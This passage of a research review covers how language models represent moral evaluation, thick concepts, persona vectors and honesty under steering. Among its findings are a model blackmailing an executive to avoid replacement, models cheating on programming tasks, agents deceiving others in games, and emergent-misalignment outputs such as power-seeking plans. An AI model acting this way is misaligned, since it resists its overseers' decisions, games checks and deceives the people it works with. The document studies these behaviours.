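The main experiment concerned attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Liga and colleagues ran each model on the worse version of a pair but copied the output of one head from its run on the better version. The resulting change in the verdict is that head's effect on the pair. Comparing these effects directly is misleading, because nearly all heads had larger effects on moral prompts than on the first control prompts. By that measure, about half of the heads or more would count as moral in every base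 model (a model without later training to follow instructions). The researchers therefore divided each head's effect by the total for all heads:

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|}$$

where $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$. In each model, they had already picked ten heads that seemed moral, using a separate set of moral pairs. If those heads really were specific to morality, their share should have been larger on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence.

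The heads did not have more influence on moral pairs than on the other four kinds. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other kinds was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so they had slightly less influence on moral pairs. Even then, they carried four to five times the share of ten randomly chosen heads, which means they weren't just responding to the word "morally".

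The models also depended on these heads. Replacing their output with its average removed 23% of the difference between the better and worse versions of moral pairs, and 28% for the other four kinds of pair, when the prompt included "morally". The researchers also tried removing the ten heads on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement written by other people. This reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

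The researchers also computed a single direction, the difference in means between the better and worse versions of the prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence pairs. Adding it to the hidden state raised the verdict on every kind of pair, including moral ones, in all 14 models. The direction computed from moral pairs alone was similar, with a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94.

### Good and bad luck

These heads had about a fifth more influence on judgements of conduct than on judgements of things, such as harvests. One explanation is that they specialise in evaluating conduct. To test this, Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle.

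Without the word "morally", the heads' share was the same for these pairs as for judgements of prudence, manners, taste and evidence. With the word, it was about halfway between the share for those judgements and the share for judgements of things. At least half of the apparent selectivity for conduct was therefore selectivity for phrases about people. The mechanism seems to cover both what is good or bad for someone and what is good or bad for someone to do.

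This complicates the two-part cruelty vector. In the toy model, necessary surgery without anaesthetic scored +1 on evaluation because the surgeon acts rightly, but the agony is terrible for the patient. If a model's evaluative direction responds to both the rightness of the act and the patient's suffering, surgery might score near or below zero, and the direction would distinguish poorly between the surgeon and the torturer.

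The study doesn't fully separate evaluation from description either. Liga and colleagues call the harvest pairs "descriptive", but a good harvest is better than a bad one, so a model has to evaluate those too. The closest control to a purely descriptive one was a task in which the model saw both versions of a pair, labelled A and B, and had to pick the one containing a certain word. Removing the ten heads hurt performance on this task little more than removing random heads did, which suggests that the ten heads matter specifically for evaluation.

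However, when models had to pick the better of the same two options by answering "A" or "B", the heads stood out clearly from random ones in only about half the models. The shared mechanism may therefore be partly one for producing evaluative words.

### Features that follow the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also examined features from 14 sparse autoencoders trained on seven of the models. They selected features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones, a common way to find "moral features". They then tested these features on a prompt that makes little sense, "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally".

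Such prompts activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral prompts did. When the researchers removed "morally" from the moral prompts, activation fell to between 1% and 33% of its previous level. When they replaced it with "socially", about half of the activation remained. A researcher who steered with these features might think they were making a model more moral while mainly adding a representation of the word "morally". The same could easily happen with "cruel". If the texts that activate a feature most strongly all contained that word, a label based on them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

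The autoencoders reconstructed each prompt fairly well but captured very little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a pair. A model needs that difference to judge which version is better, so the failure to find a moral feature in these autoencoders is weak evidence that the model has none.

### Information about the kind of standard

Models can distinguish between kinds of evaluation even though they use the same heads for them. Liga and colleagues gave models phrases followed by "is a matter of", with possible answers such as "morality", "prudence" and "manners". Each of the 14 models gave the highest probability to the annotators' category for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

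Topic alone does not explain this result. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral case in 90% of 23 sets of matching pairs that differed only in who would suffer. One example contrasts driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt", which is a moral matter, with driving off without fastening "your own seatbelt", which is mainly a prudential one.

To test whether the moral category affects the verdict, the researchers estimated a direction for moral words in eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, then removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, this weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts less or not at all. The category therefore affects moral verdicts, but most of the verdict doesn't depend on it. The result was even clearer when the researchers added a direction from non-moral towards moral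 phrases. Models became more likely to call something a moral matter when asked, but they also gave lower evaluations of everything, whether moral or not.

In four Llama models, the researchers also found a few hundred neurons whose removal weakened moral verdicts by 5% to 9% but barely changed other verdicts. In the seatbelt cases, however, removing them weakened moral and prudential verdicts about equally. The neurons seem to respond to a type of situation, such as riding without a seatbelt, more than to whether it is a moral matter.

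### Directions for moral foundations

Thick concepts such as cruelty and betrayal make finer distinctions than the one between morality and etiquette. Some evidence about these comes from research on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care covers kindness and cruelty, and loyalty covers self-sacrifice and betrayal.

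In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied five moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they collected about 200 one-sentence descriptions of violations, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. They averaged each model's hidden states on these sentences, then subtracted its average hidden state on violations of mere social convention. Both sets of sentences describe someone breaking a norm, so much of the negative evaluation should cancel out.

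They then tested the resulting vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven base models, every vector distinguished relevant posts from comparison posts, but only weakly. Even at the layer where each vector did best, the median probability across models that a relevant post would score higher than a comparison post was 61% for authority, the best foundation, and 56% for loyalty, the worst. A useless vector would get 50%. Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable", which seems too strong.

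The moral foundations of loyalty and authority were nearly the same direction in all 14 models, and posts about one differed from posts about the other by only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 models. In most models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although moral foundations theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity.

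Sparse autoencoder features gave more detail. In one Llama model, some of the features closest to the care vector responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, a distinction that would matter for cruelty. But the evidence for these labels varies. The list for the same model puts a feature for the strength of scientific evidence under fairness, and one for job titles containing "assistant" under authority. Human experts had checked the labels, which shows how easily people can read moral meaning into a feature when they are looking for it.

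To test steering, Yu and colleagues added each vector while a model filled in a questionnaire about its moral views. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer at which the score for that foundation rose steadily with steering strength. Adding a combination of the ten closest features worked at least as well in 17 of the 20 cases they tried. The changes were fairly small. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, judging by the average slope, the strongest steering vector, a fifth as long as a typical hidden state, raised scores by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

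These slopes show that each vector affects its own foundation, but to call the foundations separate, one would also need to know that it leaves the others unchanged. In a further experiment, a vector pointing from authority towards care also changed scores on a different questionnaire about personal values. The changes were in the predicted direction in about three quarters of cases, with more concern for others' welfare and less for tradition and conformity. This suggests that the vector has wide effects, though they may reflect real connections in the training text, since human values are related in the same way.

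### What moral directions share

Reblitz-Richardson compared six moral directions and found that they are distinct but overlap far more than directions for non-moral concepts do. This raises the question of what the moral directions have in common.

The part that the moral concepts share could be general evaluation. Of the six non-moral concepts, only sentiment involved evaluation. The others included tense, grammaticality and whether a noun was singular or plural. A set of non-moral evaluative concepts might well have overlapped as much as the moral ones did. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the experiment doesn't settle whether the shared part is specifically moral or reflects the emotional charge of moral text. The large cosine that Liga and his co-authors found between moral and non-moral evaluation makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

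The choice of comparison texts also affects how similar the directions appear. Reblitz-Richardson normally paired each moral sentence with its own neutral counterpart. Comparing six non-moral concepts with a single pool of neutral sentences instead raised the average cosine similarity between their directions to 0.53, about twice the 0.26 for the moral directions. Those concepts hardly overlapped in the main experiment, so the shared pool had created most of the similarity.

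The arrangement of the moral directions is also uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson found that care and sanctity grouped together more consistently than any other pair, but Yu and colleagues found sanctity isolated in most models. The studies used different models and texts, and neither result matched the grouping that the theory predicts.

One part of the study deals with combinations. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. If the direction $\hat w$ for such dilemmas were a weighted sum of the directions for care and authority, it would lie in the plane that they span. The share of it that does is

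$$S = \lVert \text{proj}_{\text{care, authority}}\,\hat w\rVert^2$$

which is 1 for a perfect fit. The average over all 15 pairs of foundations was only 0.118, though that was well above the 0.044 for mismatched foundations.

About 88% of the combination is not in the parts, which an inseparabilist might see as a small-scale version of their view, but much of this remainder is probably a difference in writing style. The dilemmas were short stories, while the texts for single foundations were plain statements. When Reblitz-Richardson ignored everything outside the space of the six moral directions, dilemmas grouped with the foundations they involved. A cruelty vector could likewise have a large part that no combination of badness and suffering explains, just because passages about cruelty tend to be more dramatic than the texts used to build the other directions.

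### How the comparison determines the result

Liga and his co-authors found a single mechanism for all kinds of evaluation, while Yu and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of moral violation. These results are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Liga and his co-authors compared better and worse versions of the same situation, which mostly cancels out the topic and leaves the evaluation. Yu and colleagues compared moral violations with breaches of convention, which cancels out much of the evaluation and leaves the topic.

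The toy model shows what this means for cruelty. Writing evaluation first and suffering second, torture is $(-1, 1)$, forgery is $(-1, 0)$ and necessary surgery without anaesthetic is $(1, 1)$. Comparing torture with another wrong gives

$$(-1, 1) - (-1, 0) = (0, 1)$$

This is a vector for suffering alone, and it fits surgery as well as it fits torture. Comparing torture with justified suffering gives

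$$(-1, 1) - (1, 1) = (-2, 0)$$

This vector represents only badness, so it applies equally to forgery and torture. A researcher who used only one of these comparisons could report that cruelty is a descriptive direction or an evaluative one, depending on which comparison they used.

In real models, neither comparison cancels perfectly. People generally consider moral violations more serious than breaches of convention, so the foundation vectors may include some extra badness. Yu and colleagues checked the emotional tone of their moral sentences and found that they weren't consistently more negative than the conventional ones. But their tool scores words, and it rated the sentences about disloyalty as positive on average. A sentence can describe a betrayal in cheerful words, so the check can't show that the moral and conventional violations were equally bad.

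### What this implies for separability

A separabilist account of a model's concepts requires a general "bad" that can combine with many different descriptions. The shared heads and direction are good evidence that models have one. If models used unrelated components for moral, aesthetic and prudential judgments, "cruel", "ugly" and "foolish" would have no evaluative part in common.

But inseparabilists can accept all of this. They don't deny that people have thin concepts, or that someone who calls an act cruel will normally agree that it is bad. The experiments asked models for thin verdicts such as "acceptable" and "wrong", so it is unsurprising that different ways of reaching the same verdict share internal mechanisms. Some of the phrases contain arguably thick words, such as "mocking", but the models never had to decide whether "mocking" was the right word for what someone did, which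 is the kind of judgment separabilists and inseparabilists disagree about.

The distinction between kinds of standard also differs from the distinction between evaluation and description. A model that knows only that something is a moral matter has very little information about what happened. Cruelty, betrayal and theft are all moral matters, but they differ in their descriptive content. The foundation vectors come closer to capturing that content, but "care" covers kindness, cruelty and neglect, so even a perfect care vector would be far from a vector for cruelty.

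No experiment could vary evaluation alone, because any pair of examples that differs in verdict also differs in facts. Researchers can instead learn the evaluation from one subject and use it in another. Liga et al. obtained a direction from examples about tents, party hosts and hedges, none of which involved cruelty, yet it changed verdicts on mocking a child. Researchers could combine this direction with descriptive directions for suffering and intent, then check whether the combination distinguishes cruel acts from careless and justified ones. Success in unfamiliar cases would be evidence that the model's concept of cruelty uses the same representation of "bad" as its concept of a badly trimmed hedge.

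## Does steering a moral trait change conduct or only wording?

Steering a moral trait can change a language model's choices as well as its wording, but the two don't always change together. In one study, steering a model towards altruism made it give away more money, while steering it towards forgiveness made it sound more forgiving but act less forgivingly in several games. Since everything a language model does is text, "conduct" here means a choice that someone could score without reading the model's explanation, such as how much it gives away or whether it cheats on a task.

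### How a persona vector is made

Much of the research on moral traits uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Bas and Novak used it for their 50 behaviours. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can start from just a plain-language description of the trait.

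*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to "evil" in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with released versions from many stages of its training. Chen and colleagues had instructed an assistant to be evil or harmless. Early versions of OLMo can't follow such instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead had the model continue texts about a man called Alex.

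They defined evil as actively seeking, out of malice, to harm or manipulate people or make them suffer. They wrote five pairs of contrasting character descriptions. In one pair, Alex "operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", while his counterpart has "a strong ethical compass". They combined each description with 20 everyday situations, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and the model wrote what happened next. Another language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for evil and for coherence. The researchers discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended character, then took the difference in means between the remaining evil and harmless ones.

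The model wrote all the texts used to build this vector, so the vector represents how the model writes when told that someone is evil, which may differ from evil itself.

To test this, the researchers steered the model on 20 new situations with neutral wording. Unsteered continuations scored about 1 or 2 out of 100 for evil. Steering raised the average by 16.5 points in the finished base model, 19.4 in the version trained as an assistant, and 32 in a second model, Apertus-8B. Random vectors and vectors built after shuffling the "evil" and "harmless" labels had almost no effect on OLMo. The effect of steering was uneven. In one comparison, the average rise was 11.2 points with a standard deviation of 26.5, so many continuations must have changed little while others became very evil.

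### Malice or a stock villain?

The steered text often describes comic-book villainy. Asked how Alex would deal with business competitors, an early version of OLMo wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". In another sample, Alex finds a security flaw in a computer system, raises an army and takes control of the world economy. In a third, a person who discovers a flaw in a system wants to "wreak havoc on the entire world" and needs only to press a button.

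A malicious person in an ordinary office would be more likely to spread a rumour or let a colleague take the blame. In one sample that comes closer to this, a colleague has left a laptop open with confidential files on the screen, and Alex advises logging in as the colleague. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose these samples as illustrations. The models are also small, and a larger one might produce subtler malice.

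The instructions may explain some of the melodrama. They describe Alex's "quiet malice" and his satisfaction in the pain he orchestrates, so the difference in means could pick up a lurid style of fiction along with the trait. But that style can't fully explain the higher evil scores. The researchers built another vector from short stories that they had requested in plain language with realistic events. It raised evil scores by an average of 12.2 points across three kinds of test, compared with 12.8 for the vector from character descriptions.

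These two vectors and a third, built from dialogues, had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, yet each raised evil scores on the other kinds of text. A researcher could therefore reasonably call any of several quite different directions "the evil vector", even within a single model and layer.

The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the steered texts using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every vector. Sadism, which is closest to cruelty, was very rare in OLMo when the vector came from dialogues. People who harm others to get what they want are ruthless or greedy, but not necessarily cruel. A vector could therefore score well for evil while rarely producing cruelty.

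The same study steered OLMo towards impoliteness, which is also a thick concept. The vector raised impoliteness scores by 38 points in the finished base model, more than twice the effect for evil. Rudeness may be easy to steer because a person can be rude through word choice alone, so changing the wording changes the conduct. The evil and impoliteness vectors also moved in parallel during training, and the researchers suggest that the model's representations of the two may be intertwined.

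### Altruism and forgiveness in games

For altruism, wording and conduct are easier to tell apart. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. They then had the steered model play economic games. The games therefore tested whether the vector transfers to a new kind of situation.

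In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. In its explanations, the word "kind" appeared about once per response under steering and almost never without it. With the vector subtracted, the model talked about "utility" instead.

This is good evidence that a vector for a moral trait can change choices. It is weaker evidence that the vector captures altruism as a virtue, because in the games that measure gifts, a larger gift always counts as more altruistic. A generous person also considers who needs the money and what else it could be used for, so these games don't distinguish generosity from extravagance.

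Steering changed the model's wording more than its conduct in the Apology Game, in which the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. Between no steering and the strongest steering, the model's altruism ratings from another language model tripled, but the amount it offered rose by only 50%.

The gap was wider for forgiveness. In one version of the Trust Game, the other player has kept all the money the model sent them. With stronger steering towards forgiveness, the model's answers were rated more forgiving, but it sent less money. It wrote of "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30 as a cautious first step.

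Steering towards forgiveness also made the model's choices less forgiving in another game, in which the other player has taken an extra $15 from a shared pool and the model can pay $5 to make them lose $15. Paying to punish someone is hard to describe as forgiveness, whereas one could defend the model's choices in the previous game, since it is possible to forgive someone without trusting them with money.

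The gap likely exists because Sun and Zhang built the vector from the model's verbal answers to dilemmas. They kept the answers that a language model rated as clearly forgiving or clearly unforgiving, and the same rater then scored the steered answers. A vector built this way should be good at producing text that the rater scores as forgiving, whether or not the model's choices match. To capture conduct, researchers could instead build the vector from choices, for example by comparing the model's hidden states when it punishes and when it lets the matter go.

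### The opposite of a virtue

Sun and Zhang found that subtracting the altruism vector made a model only slightly more selfish, and only at low strengths. With stronger negative steering, the model's gifts in the Dictator Game went up again. These results are not what we would expect if altruism and selfishness were two ends of one line.

Part of the explanation may be that a model that already keeps $85 out of $100 has little room to become more selfish. But this doesn't explain why the gifts rose. Strong steering in either direction made the model's answers less coherent, which might explain the rise.

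Another finding suggests that the vector doesn't point away from selfishness at all. Before any steering, Sun and Zhang gave the model instructions to be altruistic, instructions to be self-interested, or no such instructions. They then measured how far its hidden states lay along the altruism vector $v$. The results for self-interested instructions and for no instructions were largely the same. Writing $\bar{h}_{-}$ for the average hidden state under self-interested instructions and $\bar{h}_{0}$ for the average under none,

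$$(\bar{h}_{-} - \bar{h}_{0})\cdot v \approx 0$$

So the self-interested instructions either barely changed the hidden state or changed it at right angles to $v$. Subtracting $v$ therefore moves the model away from altruism without moving it towards selfishness, and doesn't reproduce the effect of those instructions.

The asymmetry may not be specific to virtues. Chen and colleagues also found that steering towards a trait generally works better than steering away from it, and their traits included evil and sycophancy. Opposites can also have a lot in common. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared the main directions in which hidden states vary at the two poles of a concept, and found an overlap of about 0.50 to 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Their concepts were sentiment, political leaning and depression, but the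 same could well be true of generosity and meanness, which both concern giving.

Another problem with moral traits is that the researcher has to decide what the opposite is. As the opposite of forgiveness, Sun and Zhang used instructions that emphasised accountability, caution and "appropriate boundaries". None of these is a vice, so a model steered away from forgiveness might become prudent, and there would be no reason to expect it to become vindictive. The absence of a virtue usually isn't a vice either, since someone who gives a stranger nothing isn't cruel just for that.

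Choosing a contrast is even harder for courage, because it has two opposing vices, cowardice and recklessness. A vector from cowardice to courage would probably push a model towards taking risks, and steering too strongly with it could produce recklessness. A vector from recklessness to courage might push the model towards caution. Both would be difference-in-means vectors for courage, but they could point in nearly opposite directions.

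### Emotion vectors, blackmail and cheating

Some of the clearest evidence that steering changes conduct comes from vectors for emotions, which are not moral traits. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. To get each emotion's vector, the researchers averaged the hidden states over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed the directions along which hidden states varied most in emotionally neutral text. The vectors differed mainly along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and their positions on this axis correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness.

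The vectors affected the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Applying the "blissful" vector to an activity's description raised its score by 212 points on average, and applying the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

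Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports effects on conduct as well as on stated preferences, which are still only wording. In one set of scenarios, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of cases. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it.

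Other tests used programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating, and so did reducing "calm". With less calm, the model's text was full of outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." More desperation increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning read as composed and methodical. Those cases are the reverse of the forgiveness result, because steering changed the conduct but left the wording looking normal. Scoring only the text for signs of desperation would have missed the effect there.

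The blackmail results also show why counting one kind of act is a poor measure of a vice. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead. Judged by its blackmail count, the strongly steered model would look better than the moderately steered one, although its conduct was hardly kinder. An increase in blackmail also doesn't show that a vector represents a vice, because people do wrong for many reasons, and desperation, for example, is not a form of cruelty. To tell whether steering had made a model cruel, we would need to know why it harmed someone as well as how often.

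### Is there a general direction for bad character?

A cruelty vector might also work by making the model a bad character in general. The best evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. It seems to depend on the kind of person the code implies, someone who would write insecure code without saying so.

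Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a representation of this kind of person in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing them as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in hidden states had to come from how the model represented the speaker. This avoids one weakness of the "evil" vectors, which compare texts with different wording.

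Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and took the four main directions of difference in each. The four sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Two experiments then tested whether this shared structure matters:

- Training on harmful advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the structure from the hidden states throughout training, the rate fell to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%.
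- Adding the structure to the original model, with no harmful training, produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. A random vector of the same length produced none.

These effects are large and the controls are sensible, which suggests that the model has something like a general representation of bad character. The instructions contrasted only recklessness with caution, yet adding the difference made the model's answers worse on questions about other things. Steering towards one vice could therefore produce several. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice and, as Nadaf acknowledges, may have removed its ability to represent a bad character at all. The results also come from a single model.

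In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoder features in four open models. They selected features that harmful training had strengthened and whose labels suggested a link to misalignment, such as sarcasm or manipulation. Steering with about a fifth of these made a normal model misaligned. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. The steered model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, sometimes adding that they were only hypothetical.

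In a smaller Gemma model, the three strongest features each gave a different kind of bad answer to the same prompt. One produced a would-be ruler of the world, another rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and the third calls for mass mobilisation. Most features shared the theme of pursuing power and control. The differences between the answers are compatible with Nadaf's finding, because a structure with several directions can hold several kinds of bad character, but they count against the idea that a single vector represents all of them.

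Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text that activated these features. The top results included fictional villains from fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The stock villain in the steered text therefore probably comes from stock villains on the web. The models' training data isn't public, so the pages show only the kind of text that might have formed the features.

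*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models also give less consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly under the same persona. This raises doubts about whether a misaligned model plays a stable character at all. Some of the bad behaviour may come from a weakened ability to keep characters apart.

Most of these experiments measure what a model says in answer to open-ended questions, such as whether it praises dictators, and not whether it does harm. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring conduct. It describes vectors built by subtracting a model's hidden states before harmful training from those after it. Steering with these vectors produced harmful advice that was easier to act on than the retrained model's advice. These results still don't show whether a model has become cruel,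 dishonest or reckless in particular, because the usual judge rates each answer on a general scale of alignment, which is closer to the thin concept "bad" than to any thick one.

### Steering towards a letter instead of a meaning

Some studies of moral steering use multiple-choice questions. In these studies, a vector that seems to steer a model towards a moral judgement may only be making it more likely to choose a particular letter, such as C, regardless of what that option says.

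Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with NormBank, a collection of everyday situations in which people have labelled behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant. A vector that represents the meaning "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for expected, while one that represents the letter should still favour C.

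The table gives the average effects across four models, after subtracting the effects of random vectors. Larger numbers mean a stronger push.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
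| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

In every new arrangement, the vectors' effect followed the answer's letter more than its meaning. In two of them, the vectors shifted answers slightly away from the intended meaning. When Gao and colleagues also shuffled the rows, the effect followed the letter more than the row, so the answer's position in the list doesn't explain the result. They traced 96.3% of each vector's effect on the letters to a part that made up 15.4% of its squared length.

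The result doesn't hold on Social Chemistry 101, where the labels are bad, ok and good. There, the vectors followed the meaning in all five new arrangements. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference. Gao and colleagues steered middle layers on Social Chemistry but later ones on NormBank, and when they tried a middle layer on NormBank, the vectors followed the meaning slightly more than the letter. Researchers steering a moral judgement should therefore be especially careful in later layers, where the model may already be selecting which letter to output.

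Multiple-choice and open-ended tests can also give different results for the same vector. In the two Llama 2 models that Gao and colleagues tested, a vector for refusing requests made the models much more likely to choose the refusing answer but did not increase refusals in open-ended replies. A vector for sycophancy had no useful effect on multiple-choice answers but made open-ended replies more sycophantic.

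### What the controls rule out

Most of these experiments compare the steering vector with random vectors. This shows that not just any disturbance of the model produces the effect, but it doesn't show that the vector is specific to evil, because a vector for gloomy fiction would also produce more evil output than a random one.

Neutral prompts are similarly limited as a control. In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) steered Llama 3 8B between verdicts such as "acceptable" and "wrong". They used 284 pairs of slightly different phrases, such as lying to save lives and lying to save face. They counted steering as a success only if it shifted the verdict by more than it usually shifted the next word in sentences about neutral topics, such as the weather or the capital of France. At the best strength, steering succeeded on 20.1% of pairs. The control can show that an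 effect is larger than background noise. But the neutral sentences don't involve honesty, so they don't test whether the vector separates lying from tact or exaggeration.

NormBank allows a stricter comparison because each pair describes the same behaviour in the same setting and varies only the circumstances that make it taboo or expected. On these pairs, the vectors followed the answer letter. In an experiment with looser comparisons and fixed letters, this effect could easily have been mistaken for moral steering.

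For vices, the cases need to match in valence instead. The evil and impoliteness vectors would be a natural starting point, because the two may be intertwined. A researcher could apply each vector to the same situations and ask readers, without telling them which vector was used, whether Alex is being malicious or merely rude. If readers couldn't tell, the evil vector would have captured little more than unpleasantness.

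## How well does steering work for honesty?

Steering can make large language models considerably more honest, if honesty means stating their beliefs or disclosing information they have. The best results come from models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. But hardly any experiments test whether a steered model can recognise when candour is appropriate, and honesty resembles courage or kindness because it requires that judgement.

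### Four things researchers call honesty

Suppose an AI assistant has reviewed some code, missed a security flaw and since learned of it. The customer asks how the review went. There are at least four ways to judge whether the answer is honest:

- Whether it is true. "The code is safe" is false. But an assistant that had never heard of the flaw would also fail this test, although it would only be mistaken.
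- Whether it matches what the assistant believes. This test excuses the mistaken assistant and catches the one that knows better.
- Whether it discloses what the assistant knows. "I checked all forty files" may be true and sincerely believed, yet it hides the flaw.
- Whether it shows the virtue of honesty. An honest person would tell the customer about the flaw but needn't tell a stranger who might exploit it.

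Scale Labs, part of the company that helped build a leading honesty benchmark, points out that a knowledgeable model could get a perfect accuracy score and still be willing to deceive people.

The choice between belief and disclosure also matters a lot. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents play a game in which they choose between four rooms. Three hold food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room" where an agent loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is the death room, and nobody tells it to deceive the others. Casey and colleagues count that agent as deceptive if it neither shares the information nor uses it to help the others.

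By that standard, eight leading models deceived in 73% of 392 games. Yet only one game was classed as involving false statements about a room or the agent's own knowledge. Most deceptive agents suggested the death room to someone else, kept quiet or went along with a plan that put another agent there. A test for false statements alone would probably have missed most of this deception.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing honesty as a virtue. In one of its dilemmas, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager will cost that person a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and tended to favour it less as the cost rose. This measures how much a model would give up for honesty, but not whether it can recognise when silence is better.

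The first two kinds of honesty are easy to define without making value judgments. Disclosure is harder to define this way, because someone has to decide which facts the listener is owed. A vector that made a model say what it believes could capture the whole concept if "honest" is purely descriptive, as Frank Jackson thought it might be, but only part of it if honesty is a virtue.

### From truth directions to MASK

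Researchers began steering towards honesty in 2023 with two methods. In representation engineering, Andy Zou and colleagues had a model process the same statements under instructions to be honest and to be deceptive, then used the difference between the hidden states as a steering direction. In inference-time intervention, Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to find attention heads that distinguished true answers from false ones, then pushed those heads' outputs towards truth while the model answered questions. *The Road To Honest AI*, a commentary on representation engineering, says the appeal is that researchers might make a model honest by finding and activating whatever represents honesty in it.

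Li and colleagues measured success by whether answers were true, which mixes honesty with knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate the two. They asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. On this approach, a model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but not dishonest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include asking the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or stand by an earlier lie. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

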